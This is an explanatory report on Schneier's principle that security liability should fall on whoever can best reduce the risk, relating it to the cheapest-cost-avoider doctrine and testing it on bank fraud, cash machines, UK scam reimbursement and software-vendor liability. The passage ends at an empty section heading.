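# Schneier's principle: put liability on whoever can fix the risk

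## What Schneier argued, and how the argument works

Schneier's principle is that the party best able to reduce a security risk should bear the cost when the harm occurs. It comes from computer security in the early 2000s, when a company could sell insecure software and leave its customers to bear the losses. Law and economics already had a similar rule, called the cheapest cost avoider, and Schneier's 2026 essays extend the argument to AI.

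Bruce Schneier is a security technologist. In 1999 he founded Counterpane Internet Security, which monitored other organizations' networks for intruders. A profile by SEAK Experts, *Bruce Schneier*, lists fourteen books, a lectureship at the Harvard Kennedy School and a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Liability here means a legal duty to pay for a harm. An externality is a harm that a decision causes to people other than the one who made it. For example, a factory saves money by dumping waste into a river, and people downstream get sick. Making the factory liable for the sickness is one way to turn that harm into an expense for the factory.

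This report uses the label "Schneier's principle" for convenience; Schneier did not coin it. "Schneier's law", named by the writer Cory Doctorow in 2004, is a different idea and does not concern liability. It holds that anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break, so the designer's failure to break it proves very little. In a 2011 post, *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traced the idea back to Charles Babbage in 1864.

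### From software makers to a general rule

"Liability and Security" (Schneier, 2002), an essay in Schneier's monthly newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, sets out a program in three steps. First, legislatures or courts make software vendors liable for vulnerabilities in their products, and make companies liable for mishandling their customers' data. Second, those companies buy insurance against the new liability. Third, the insurers, who now pay for the failures, charge less to clients with better security, so clients improve their security, much as a warehouse owner fits strong locks to lower the premium. Schneier thought the first step would lead to the other two without anyone having to arrange them. The essay names software makers and the companies that hold people's data as the parties to make liable, but does not yet give a general rule for deciding who should be liable.

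The test begins to appear in June 2003, in Schneier's *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Science, and Research and Development* (2003) of the U.S. House of Representatives. He discussed what he called "ancillary risks", the dangers that one network's security decisions create for everybody else. For example, a criminal who takes over a home computer can use it to attack strangers. When the SQL Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's software in January 2003, estimates of worldwide losses ran to tens of billions of dollars, and Microsoft's own losses were far smaller. Schneier argued that the companies and network owners who could improve security had no reason to do it.

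By November 2003, Schneier had turned this into a prescription. *Liability changes everything* reused much of the 2002 essay but added that policy should change the incentives of organizations "in the best position to fix the problem". A year later, *Computer Security and Liability* said that liability makes the best-placed party responsible.

In April 2005 Schneier extended the rule from software to banking. In *Mitigating Identity Theft*, he wanted financial institutions to be liable for fraudulent transactions because they were in the best position to "mitigate" the risk. The change of verb from "fix" is useful because a bank cannot fix the gullibility of people who answer fake e-mails, but it can make a stolen password worth much less. He gave the broadest version that October in *A Real Remedy for Phishers*, a *Wired* column about phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people out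 of their passwords. Schneier (2005) called it a "universally true" precept that responsibility for a risk should lie with whoever is "in the best position to mitigate the risk", and said this arrangement gives the best security. Schneier (2007), in *Solving Identity Theft*, used nearly the same words.

In September 2009, an Illinois couple's lawsuit against their bank prompted Schneier's post *Eliminating Externalities in Financial Security*, which comes nearest to giving the rule a name. Schneier called it "an important security principle" that the person with the ability to mitigate a risk should be responsible for it. The 2005 wording is the better one to hold Schneier to, because this shorter version drops the comparison in "best position" and so gives no guidance where several parties can each reduce the risk a little.

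### The premises

The argument starts from the premise that firms minimize their own costs. A software vendor weighs the cost of extra developers, fewer features and a later release against the cost of patches, some bad press and a few lost sales, and usually finds that insecurity is cheaper. In the 2002 essay Schneier described firms as minimizing a "cost * risk product", which cannot be literally right because that product is smallest when spending is zero. His examples make sense if the firm minimizes the sum of what it spends on security and what it expects to lose without it. If firms behave this way, vendors are not being stupid or lazy, and urging them to do better will not change them. In the testimony Schneier granted that businesses "probably spend about the right amount on security", given the risks to themselves.

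That amount is wrong for everyone else because of the externality. Schneier argues this in words, but it can also be put in notation. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and cuts expected losses, across everyone affected, by *B*, and the vendor bears only a fraction *s* of those losses. Society gains from the precaution whenever *C* < *B*, but the vendor gains only when *C* < *sB*. In an invented example, a security review costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of expected losses, of which the vendor would suffer $1 million. Skipping the review makes sense for the vendor but leaves the world $8 million worse off. Liability works by raising *s*. Vendors would still not need to make perfect software, because a review that cost $12 million would be a waste even if the vendor paid for every loss.

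So far nothing explains why customers put up with this. If buyers could see which products were secure, they would pay less for the bad ones, and the vendor would feel the cost through its sales. Schneier (2005), in *Sue Companies, Not Coders*, gave several reasons why they can't. Some markets have a monopoly. In others, file formats and existing equipment lock the customer in, or no competitor bothers to compete on security. And an average buyer can hardly ever tell a secure product from one with a confident advertising campaign. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Liability for bugs is part of the solution* (2005) made the same point with an idea it took from the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, that software is a "market for lemons". Sellers know the quality and buyers don't, so buyers assume the worst and good products fail to drive out bad ones. (Anderson and Schneier came to the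 economics of security independently, as Schneier (2006), in *It's the Economy, Stupid*, tells it.)

This premise supports the argument better when strangers are harmed than when the customer is. Several of Schneier's readers objected that a customer who buys cheap, insecure software is a party to the deal and bears the consequences, so there is no externality. In the comments under *Liabilities and Software Vulnerabilities*, a companion post to the October 2005 column, Schneier answered that other people's infected machines make everyone's security worse, comparing this to vaccination. That is a good answer for harm to strangers, but it doesn't help with harm to the customer. There, the case depends on the claim that customers cannot judge what they buy or cannot go elsewhere. Schneier also argued that even without an externality, the "principle of loss allocation" would put the risk on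 whoever can reduce it most cheaply.

That reply brings out an easily missed premise, that liability should fall on whoever is able to reduce the risk. The argument's other claims are that firms are self-interested, that the costs fall on others and that buyers are helpless. Together they show that the wrong people are paying, but not who should pay instead. Ability matters because shifting a loss onto people who can do nothing about it gives them a reason to fix the problem but no way to do so.

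Schneier (2006), in *Make Vendors Liable for Bugs*, illustrated the principle with a sign on shop tills that promises a free purchase to any customer who doesn't get a receipt. A dishonest clerk steals by keeping sales off the register. The owner wants to prevent this but isn't there, so the sign gives the customer, who is, a reason to check for a receipt. Schneier wrote that security should "align interest with capability", an idea broader than liability, since the sign works without a lawsuit. He also gave a warning from Italy, where the government tried to catch tax-dodging shops by fining customers who left without a receipt. Customers resented being stopped by the police, and the threat of a fine worked less well than the offer of a reward.

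A firm that can fix a security risk will spend more on security if it bears the cost of failures. Schneier deliberately left open what the firm should do. According to an article he quoted in *New York Times on Identity Theft* in July 2005, he wanted Congress to drop detailed instructions about what to encrypt or strengthen and make the financial industry carry the burden. In the April 2005 essay, he guessed that banks might use daily withdrawal limits, delays on large transfers and call-backs, but said he didn't know what the final mix would be. Leaving that choice to the bank is an advantage over regulation by checklist, because the bank knows its own systems better than a legislature does. Schneier accepted that vendors would raise their prices to cover the improvements. But customers already pay for bad software through security products, consultants and losses, and in *Information Security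 and Externalities*, a 2007 update of the Computerworld essay, he thought they might as well pay to have the problem fixed.

The weakest part of the argument is probably its reliance on insurers. The 2002 program needs them to tell good security from bad, which ordinary buyers can't do. Schneier was confident in insurers because they pay the claims and so have every motive to learn. But financial pressure leads firms to adopt whatever security the people checking can see, and the same essay gives firewalls as an example. They became universal because auditors began to demand them and because a company without one might look negligent in court. The result, according to Schneier, was that everyone had a firewall "whether it does any good or not".

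### Why the company and not the programmer

Under Schneier's principle, liability for insecure software falls on the company rather than the individual developer, because the company decides how to trade security against staff, features and release dates. In October 2005 Espiner (2005), in *Developers 'should be liable' for security holes*, reported that Howard Schmidt, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, wanted software developers to be personally accountable for the security of their code. Schneier replied that this would give angry users someone to sue but leave the externality where it was.

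In the comments on Schneier's companion post, one programmer pointed out that programmers rarely choose their tools and never their schedule, and asked whether anyone would drive over a bridge whose engineer had been given a month and a tiny budget. Another predicted that the company would blame an employee and carry on as before. Schneier agreed with a reader who thought the link between the quality of a programmer's work and their legal exposure was too diffuse to guide anybody. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Following up "Liability for Bugs"* (2005) also blamed organizations more than bad code, since flaws reach customers when testing misses them or finds them too late to fix.

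Schmidt soon protested that the press had got him wrong and that he supported neither personal liability for developers nor liability for vendors. Schneier's argument holds even if Schmidt never took the position it criticized, because it explains who is in the "best position" to fix a risk. That is the party that controls the budget and the schedule, since the developer who wrote the code may have known about the flaw and been unable to do anything about it.

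### All of the liability, or a share of it

Schneier's texts differ on how much the best-placed party should pay. In 2003, he wrote that software vendors should not bear all of the liability, because the attacker, whoever wrote the attack tool and the network owner also had a part in it. He objected that the network owner was paying for everything. In *Information Security and Liabilities*, Schneier (2008) wanted vendors to be liable "when they are at fault" and trusted the courts to divide up the rest, as they do after a car crash that involves two drivers, a faulty car and a wet road. For identity theft, he wanted financial institutions to bear the responsibility, "all of it".

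Some of the conflict is only apparent. In the phishing column, Schneier notes that American banks already paid most of the direct losses under a rule called Regulation E, while victims bore the lost time, the stress and the damage to their credit records. "All of it" therefore means, in part, every kind of loss. But this doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because in the April 2005 essay he holds the bank responsible "regardless of what the user does", which is about how to divide the loss between the bank and the user.

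One way to reconcile the texts, though Schneier doesn't spell it out, is to ask whether the victim can do anything useful to prevent the loss. The owner of a corporate network can install patches and configure a firewall properly. If the vendor paid for every break-in, the owner would have less reason to do so, so it makes sense for the owner to bear some of the loss. The vendor can still have enough reason to act when it bears only part of the loss. In the invented case above, the $2 million review would be worth buying if the vendor bore more than a fifth of the losses. Schneier wrote that the account holders in the Illinois case, however, could neither audit nor improve the bank's security. Making them bear part of the loss would therefore not lead to any extra care.

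The one weak point in this reading is that account holders can protect their own passwords, as a commenter pointed out within an hour of the 2009 post. Schneier had already answered this objection in 2005, and he repeated his answer in the post. He argued that keeping a password secret and a computer free of viruses are not "reasonable requirements for most users". The test therefore has to be what ordinary people will manage in practice, rather than whether a victim could conceivably have prevented the fraud. A bank and its customers are likely to disagree about that question of fact.

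## The older idea in law and economics: the cheapest cost avoider

Courts had to settle disputes of this kind long before computer passwords existed. On January 4, 1944, a barge called the *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York harbor after two men from a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps were nearby and could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have been aboard had left the evening before, so nobody knew it was leaking and it sank.

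Judge Learned Hand wrote the opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. He reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the size *L* of the resulting loss and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is careless if *B* is less than *P* times *L*. (*B* here is the cost of a precaution, whereas earlier it stood for the losses that a precaution prevents.) Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours. The owner therefore recovered all of the collision damage, which an attendant could not have prevented, but only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking, a third each from the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug.

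Lawyers call this kind of liability negligence. A party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Hand's formula states the idea better than it describes what judges do. Hand put no numbers into it, and Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, counts only eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test and none in which he applied it.

### From Coase to Calabresi

Hand assumed that it matters who pays, but the economist Ronald Coase worked out when it doesn't. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues, against the usual view, that the problem of a factory whose smoke harms the neighbors is "of a reciprocal nature". Stopping the smoke would harm the factory, so the question is which harm to allow.

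His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbor's crops. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the steer costs $3 in damages. If the cattle-raiser isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the steer, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the third steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, though the law determines which of them ends up richer.

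This works only if bargaining is free, which Coase himself called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, argues that Coase never meant to offer a theorem and used free bargaining as a convenient fiction to expose a mistake in the standard theory of externalities. Once bargaining costs money, Coase wrote, the initial assignment of rights does affect how well the economy works. Software with a million users must be one of the worst cases for bargaining. Even if every user would gain by contributing two dollars to a fix, someone would have to collect the money, and each user would do better to let the others pay.

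In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a professor at Yale Law School, took up the problem of how the law can find the cheap solution when the parties won't bargain their way to it. Hackney's *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (2014) recounts that he gave accident law the goal of reducing "the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents", with justice as a constraint on how to pursue it. To work out who should pay when no bargain will happen, *The Costs of Accidents* imagines one of the kind Coase described. Suppose the law puts the loss on a random person. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to behave differently.

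Two years later, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed a test that a court could use, in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. Under Hand's formula, a judge or jury has to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of preventing it. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed that the court leave that comparison to one of the parties. The court would decide only which party was in the best position to compare the two costs and act on the result, and would make that party pay for the accident, which gives it a strong reason to compare the costs correctly.

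This is very close to Schneier's 2005 wording, but Schneier mentions only acting, while Calabresi and Hirschoff also require the party to be good at judging whether action is worthwhile. They noticed that one party may be better at judging and another at acting, in which case the court has to compare their advantages. This is often true of software. A vendor knows what a fix would cost and can ship it, but may not know whether a customer uses the program to run a hospital or to store recipes. Schneier comes near the fuller test when he leaves the choice of measures to the firm, since that makes sense only if the firm can tell which measures are worth having. The 1972 wording is more useful in hard cases. Segal's *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (2026) builds on it for AI.

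### One flaw under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A flaw in a program exposes each of its 1 million users to an expected loss of $10, or $10 million in all. The vendor can remove 80% of the loss with a $2 million fix. Each user can also halve whatever loss remains by taking a precaution, perhaps an extra login step, that costs 50 cents' worth of trouble.

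If users bear all the losses, the vendor has no reason to spend anything. Each user spends 50 cents to cut an expected loss of $10 to $5.

Under strict liability, the vendor pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. It spends $2 million to cut that bill from $10 million to $2 million. But users get all their losses back, so they gain nothing from the extra login step and skip it. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

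Lawmakers can deal with the moral hazard by denying compensation to careless users, a rule called contributory negligence. A user who skips the login step saves 50 cents but now bears an expected loss of $2, so users take the step. The vendor still makes the fix because, even if users are careful, it would owe $5 million without the fix and $1 million with it.

| Rule | Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
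|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all losses | Users | $0.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Vendor strictly liable, users always compensated | Vendor | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Vendor strictly liable, careless users lose their claim | Both | $2.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million |

Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist who worked out much of the theory of accident law, uses a similar example with drivers and cyclists in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). The total cost is 15 if nobody takes care, 14 if only the cyclists do, 13 if only the drivers do and 11 if both do. Strict liability alone leads only the drivers to take care, so the total falls to 13. Shavell warns that the idea of a least-cost avoider "may be misleading" in such cases. Each side's care is still worth having after the other has been careful, so there is no single right party to pick. The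 idea fits accidents that either party could prevent entirely. If the injurer can do that for $10 and the victim for $20, only the injurer should act.

Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider is the party whose action gives the lowest sum of losses and precaution costs, even if another party saves more per dollar spent. In the software example, users can cut losses by $5 million by spending half a million, which saves ten dollars per dollar spent, while the vendor's fix saves only four. The vendor is still the cheapest cost avoider, because the sum is lower when the vendor alone acts.

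Splitting the loss by a fixed percentage can't get both sides to act in this example, because each would have to bear more than half of it. If users take the login step, the vendor's fix saves $4 million, so the vendor must bear more than half of the losses before it will spend $2 million on the fix. If the vendor has made the fix, the login step saves a user $1, so users must also bear more than half before they will spend 50 cents on it. Payment has to depend on what each party did. A negligence rule also achieves this. If the vendor is liable only when it skips the fix, it makes the fix, and users, who now bear the remaining losses, take the login step. The total is again $3.5 million. Of Schneier's remarks about sharing liability, the 2008 one, that vendors should be liable "when they are at fault", fits this example better than any fixed percentage would.

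The two rules that get both the vendor and the users to act still leave $1 million of losses that neither side's care prevents. Strict liability with the contributory negligence defense puts this loss on the vendor, and negligence puts it on the users. In *Sharing Residual Liability*, Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) find that dividing this kind of loss may be optimal, although legal systems have traditionally put all of it on one side.

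Who bears the leftover loss also affects precautions that a court can't check, such as Shavell's example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Under negligence, a driver has no legal reason to do more than the court will verify, but a strictly liable driver gains from every glance that prevents an accident. The same is true of vendors, which is a serious argument for strict liability in security, where Schneier had already seen companies buy firewalls to satisfy their auditors. But strict liability creates the same problem for users, who have no reason to do more than pass the court's test of care if passing it guarantees them compensation.

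The contributory negligence defense can also leave prevention to the party for whom it is more expensive. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. A court that asks only whether the victim's precaution cost less than the accident will find the victim careless. An injurer who knows this may do nothing and leave the victim to prevent the accident, for $45 more than necessary. To avoid this in the software case, a court would have to judge users as if the vendor had taken its own precautions, and require only the user precautions that would still be worth taking.

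In practice, simple strict liability may do better than the table suggests. Moving the loss from users to the vendor saves $1.5 million, and getting users to act as well saves another half million. Disputes over who had turned on the login step would use up some of that half million. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar a victim receives. Moral hazard is also weaker when compensation is incomplete, because someone who could lose ten years of family photographs has a reason to be careful whatever the vendor would pay.

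### Are a customer's losses an externality?

In this example the vendor's own customers bear all the losses, so the earlier objection that such losses are not an externality applies again. A reader named Peter Pearson, commenting on Schneier's 2007 essay, imagined buying insecure software because it could put "animated dancing pigs" in office memos. If the buyer cares more about the pigs than about security, price and contract can serve the purpose that Schneier wants liability to serve.

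This is correct when customers are well informed. Users who understood the flaw would pay up to $4 more for the fixed program, because the fix and the login step together lower their expected cost from $5.50 to $1.50. The fix costs only $2 a copy, so a vendor that made it could raise its price and still take customers from its rivals, even if it faced no liability.

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) uses food poisoning in restaurants to show how this fails when customers know less. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they avoid the dirty ones and liability makes no difference. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for it, so none has a reason to. If diners are wrong even about the average, they also eat out too often or too seldom. Software buyers can seldom judge a product's security, so they are probably in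 one of the last two situations.

Shavell notes that customers who know they can't judge the risk might insist on a guarantee, which would make the seller strictly liable by agreement. Software companies have instead generally disclaimed all responsibility in their license agreements, as several of Schneier's commenters complained. Customers may accept these terms because they don't understand the risk or because they prefer a lower price, but we can't tell which from the disclaimers alone.

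Schneier's other reply, that customers are locked in, is weaker before the sale than after it. Even a monopolist selling to informed buyers would profit from a $2 fix that was worth $4 to each of them, because it could charge for the fix. After the sale, the customer has already paid, leaving would be expensive, and the vendor gains little from repairing the old version.

Harm to strangers is different, because strangers aren't party to the sale. Shavell compares taxi passengers with the pedestrians whom taxis hit. Even perfectly informed passengers won't pay extra to protect pedestrians, so without liability the fare is too low and too many taxis are on the road. Pearson accepted that insecure computers harm strangers, but he blamed the users, whose browser settings and habits also let criminals in, and wanted to hold them responsible for what their machines did. Liable users would have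 a reason to demand safer software, but they would still need to recognize it, so Pearson's remedy depends on the same knowledge that ordinary buyers lack.

### How the idea reached computer security

The rule appeared in a newspaper column about computer security two years before Schneier's liability program. In *Managing Online Security Risks* (Varian, 2000), published in *The New York Times* on June 1, the Berkeley economist Hal Varian argued that a security analysis should identify the weak points, the people in a position to fix them, and also what those people stand to gain or lose. He wanted the law to assign liability to the party best able to manage the risk, and expected that party to buy insurance.

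Varian saw that insurance could defeat the purpose of liability, since a fully insured company has little reason to spend money on security. He argued that insurers would reward good practice. They already give discounts to office buildings with enough sprinklers, and could do the same for companies that install security patches within two weeks of release. He admitted that most insurers didn't yet know enough about computers to do this. That gap matters because, according to Shavell's later analysis, insurers that can't observe how careful a client is will usually sell only partial cover, and the client will still take less care than it should.

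Schneier's 2002 program closely resembles Varian's argument, including the step from liability to insurance and the comparison with a well-protected building. There is no record of whether Schneier took any of it from Varian.

The link with Ross Anderson is clearer. His 2001 paper "Why Information Security Is Hard" applied economics to security failures, including cash machine fraud in Britain and America. Schneier (2006), in *Economics and Information Security*, called the paper "brilliant" but again described his own essays and talks from the same period as independent work. He was writing from the fifth meeting of a workshop that began at Berkeley in 2002 to bring together economists, lawyers and computer security researchers. Anderson credited Varian with noticing in 2000 that people will pay to stop a virus from wiping their own disks but not to stop it from attacking somebody else.

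The evidence that Schneier drew on Calabresi is weaker. His 2005 phrase "principle of loss allocation" sounds like law and economics, which suggests that he had come across the legal idea by then, but he could have learned it from almost anyone in the field.

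## Testing the principle on bank fraud and insecure software

Schneier's main example of liability working is the credit card. In the US, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's loss to a thief to $50, and the card company is responsible for the rest. A second statute protects people who use debit cards. MacCarthy points out in *Government and Private Sector Roles in Providing Information Security in the U.S* that banks can't pass these losses on to their cardholders, so they have a good reason to prevent them. Schneier wrote in the 2009 post that card companies responded by building systems that spot suspicious transactions, and that hardly any of their security tries to check who is holding the card.

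Schneier gave no fraud figures from before the cap, so it's hard to tell how much of this the cap caused. He also admitted that the card companies had "pushed most of the actual costs onto the merchants", which fits the principle poorly. A shop that accepts a stolen card number over the internet usually loses both the goods and the payment. It can watch for odd orders, but it can't redesign the card or see the cardholder's other purchases.

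Merchants also created a risk for the banks that issued cards, which bore most of the loss if hackers stole card numbers from a shop or a payment processor and used them elsewhere. Visa and MasterCard responded with security rules, which they merged into one standard in 2004 and imposed through contracts, with fines for firms that didn't comply. By Visa's count, the share of the largest merchants that had passed a compliance check rose from 36% in December 2006 to about 90% in 2009. MacCarthy thinks that enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission helped, and notes that some firms suffered breaches after passing the check. The statute put the loss on the card industry, which then used contracts to move some of the cost and work to other firms. We would expect this from Coase's argument when companies already deal with each other.

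### Cash machines in two countries

The card example lacks a comparison with a place where customers bore the loss. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* provides one for cash machines in the early 1990s. He had advised in a dozen court cases over withdrawals that customers said they had never made.

British banks claimed their systems were infallible and told customers who complained that they must be lying, mistaken or defrauded by a friend or relative. One bank had a policeman prosecuted after he complained about six withdrawals, worth £460, that he didn't remember making. A court convicted him, and he cleared his name only on appeal. The trial revealed that the bank had another 150 to 200 disputed transactions and had investigated none of them.

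American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud. Anderson credits this rule to a court case, *Judd v Citibank*, though the Electronic Fund Transfer Act also puts the burden of proof on the bank. False claims cost an American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers predicted that such a rule would bring a huge number of them.

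Anderson found that British banks spent more on security than American banks, even though the American banks paid for fraud. British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used only software. He thought the British banks wanted the hardware so that they could point to it in disputes. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, later added that British banks also suffered more fraud. They called this moral hazard on the banks' side, because staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously became careless. Anderson and Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, put the Netherlands in the same group as Britain.

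This evidence is suggestive at best. The two countries differ in many ways besides liability, and Anderson and Moore don't give their fraud rates. The explanation also came after the fact. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls that the low American spending puzzled him until Hal Varian suggested moral hazard in 2000. Higher American spending would have seemed to support the principle too. The $15,000 figure and the uninvestigated complaints are more useful because they relate directly to how customers and banks behaved.

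Schneier's 2009 post was about an Illinois case that resembles the British ones. In February 2007 someone used Marsha Shames-Yeakel's user name and password to take $26,500 from the credit line on her home. The money went through a bank in Hawaii to one in Austria, which refused to return it. Her bank, Citizens Financial, billed her and her husband for it, reported them as delinquent and threatened to foreclose on their home. They wrote 19 letters disputing the debt, then began to pay. In 2009 a court let them sue the bank for relying on a password alone, but did not find that the bank had been careless.

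One of Schneier's readers asked why a bank would accept the loss from card fraud but fight a customer over a home credit line. Another noted that the software that flags odd card purchases could just as easily flag a large transfer abroad. A third thought that banks would improve security whoever was liable, as long as the law was clear, because customers who bore the risk would choose safer banks. Britain's experience with cash machines is evidence against this, because customers there knew they would probably have to pay and that didn't make the banks careful.

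### When the customer helps the thief

Schneier's argument is harder to apply to phishing, because the customer hands over the password. Ian Grigg replied to Schneier's phishing column in *Blaming the Banks won't work* (Financial Cryptography, 2005). He argued that phishing attacks the user through the browser, and that the bank isn't involved in that exchange and can do little except tell people not to fall for it. If banks became harder targets, he argued, criminals would turn to companies such as Amazon and eBay, and the firms that had designed insecure browsers and operating systems would still pay nothing. He also argued that customers who always got their money back would stop being careful, until banks had no choice but to turn off online banking.

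A commenter, Thomas Barker, answered that telling good transactions from bad ones is a bank's job. He suggested that banks text customers to confirm any large transfer, which resembles the call-backs Schneier had already suggested. Grigg conceded that banks had cut their own risks to almost nothing at their customers' expense, but still thought too many other companies shared the blame.

Britain has since gone further by requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves, for example by posing as their bank. The rule, set by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), took effect in October 2024. The victim's bank pays, normally within five business days, and recovers half from the bank that received the money. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and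 may refuse a customer who didn't take enough care, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability played a material part in the fraud. The rule excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023. The monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million people sent. Banks returned 65% of the losses, up from 54%.

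Before the rule, a bank that hosted a fraudster's account generally paid nothing. Afterward, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm said its projected losses had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It started holding back risky payments and monitoring incoming ones more closely. Banks could therefore reduce this fraud, because they handle the payments.

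Some of the fall would probably have happened without the rule, because firms with unusually high fraud tend to drift back towards the average, and some of them were also catching up with better-run rivals. But fraud might also have grown without the rule. Frontier Economics concluded that the rule was a key driver of the fall, but couldn't measure how much it contributed, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no control group.

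There is little sign so far of the carelessness Grigg predicted. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the fraud. The PSR reported no evidence of reckless behavior. But several banks told Frontier Economics they found the standard of care hard to enforce, and a few suspected that false claims had risen. The evidence so far is also a weak test of Grigg's prediction, because only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed in January 2025, and a protection can't make people careless if they have never heard of it. A better reason to doubt the prediction is that reimbursement doesn't undo all the harm. In a PSR survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects such as distress or loss of trust.

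The evidence better supports Grigg's point about criminals changing targets. Losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, were stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. That rise affects whether the policy was worth having. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the £73 million fall left a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If we add £18 million to that gain for scams that victims had yet to report, and subtract the whole £39 million rise in international scams on the assumption that the rule caused it, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive, because it expects that fraud would have grown without the rule.

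He was also right that other companies could help. About 69% of these scams, accounting for 30% of the money, start on online platforms, and another 12%, accounting for 31% of the money, start with calls or texts. Neither the platforms nor the phone companies owe anything under the rule. Splitting the loss evenly between the two banks still works reasonably well, because each will pay for any measure that saves more than twice its cost. Making a third party share the loss would weaken the banks' incentives somewhat, but platforms may have cheap precautions that they have never had a reason to take because they bear none of the loss.

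### Can a software maker pay?

Banks can usually survive paying for fraud, but a small software company may not survive its first serious claim. In *Why Making Software Companies Liable Will Not Improve Security* (Paul's Pontifications, 2007), the programmer Paul Johnson imagines a small vendor whose product has one bad flaw. Criminals exploit the flaw against many customers at once, and the vendor faces a claim for a million dollars. Even careful developers occasionally ship a flaw like this, so Johnson thought liability would ruin companies more or less at random.

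The objection is stronger if the vendor is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If the vendor in Johnson's example owns $200,000, it can lose only a fifth of the million dollars, however much liability the law imposes. Liability could then bankrupt the vendor and still not give it enough incentive to take all the precautions worth taking.

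The usual reply is insurance, as in Schneier's 2002 program. Johnson doubted that an insurer could tell from outside how carefully a company writes its code. Anderson and Moore worried that a single flaw in a popular product could hit all of its users at once, so an insurer couldn't spread the risk as it does with house fires. They thought even Microsoft probably couldn't buy insurance if vendors became liable.

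Another reply is to make vendors pay only when they are at fault, as Schneier proposed in 2008, or to give them a safe harbor, which protects them from claims if they follow approved practices. Johnson had seen something like a safe harbor while writing software for medical devices. His team left a standard tool for finding likely coding errors out of its official process because inspectors would have wanted a signed, dated printout with a written answer to every warning. A reader who wrote software for drug trials said that complying with such rules was manageable. Johnson's story is still a good warning that a safe harbor can reward paperwork over security, and a legislature that wants one should keep the list of approved practices short and revise it often.

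Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is the clearest case of the problem of ability to pay, because volunteers write much of it and give it away. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The costs of liability* asked in 2007 whether liability would fall on the author of nmap, a free tool for examining networks, on Red Hat, which sells an open-source operating system, or on Apple, which puts free components into its own products. Grigg suggested in the comments that it would fall on the companies that sell the software, not the people who give it away.

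Schneier's principle leads to much the same answer, for a better reason. Apple chooses which components to include, and has the money to test them and the means to send out a fix. A volunteer has no budget and no contact with most users, and could most easily avoid liability by no longer publishing. The hard cases lie between these two, such as the volunteers Johnson imagined, who lose their protection because a bank once donated money for their web server.

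He also thought everyone would blame everyone else. In his example, thieves trick a bank's customers into installing malicious software, then exploit a flaw in the bank's web pages and another in its database. The bank, its contractors, two software vendors and several insurers spend a year or two arguing. A reader of the Shostack blog raised a similar difficulty about patches. If a vendor releases a fix and the customer doesn't install it, the customer seems to be at fault, unless the vendor rushed the fix and it doesn't work properly.

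Britain's bank rule avoids most of these arguments by fixing each bank's share of the loss in advance. That is easy for a payment, which has one sending bank, one receiving bank and a known amount. A software failure may involve many companies, and the loss may be hard to measure, such as a week of lost business. As Schneier said, courts divide up losses of this kind after car crashes, but they have had a century of experience with those cases.

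### Quality signals and boiler inspectors

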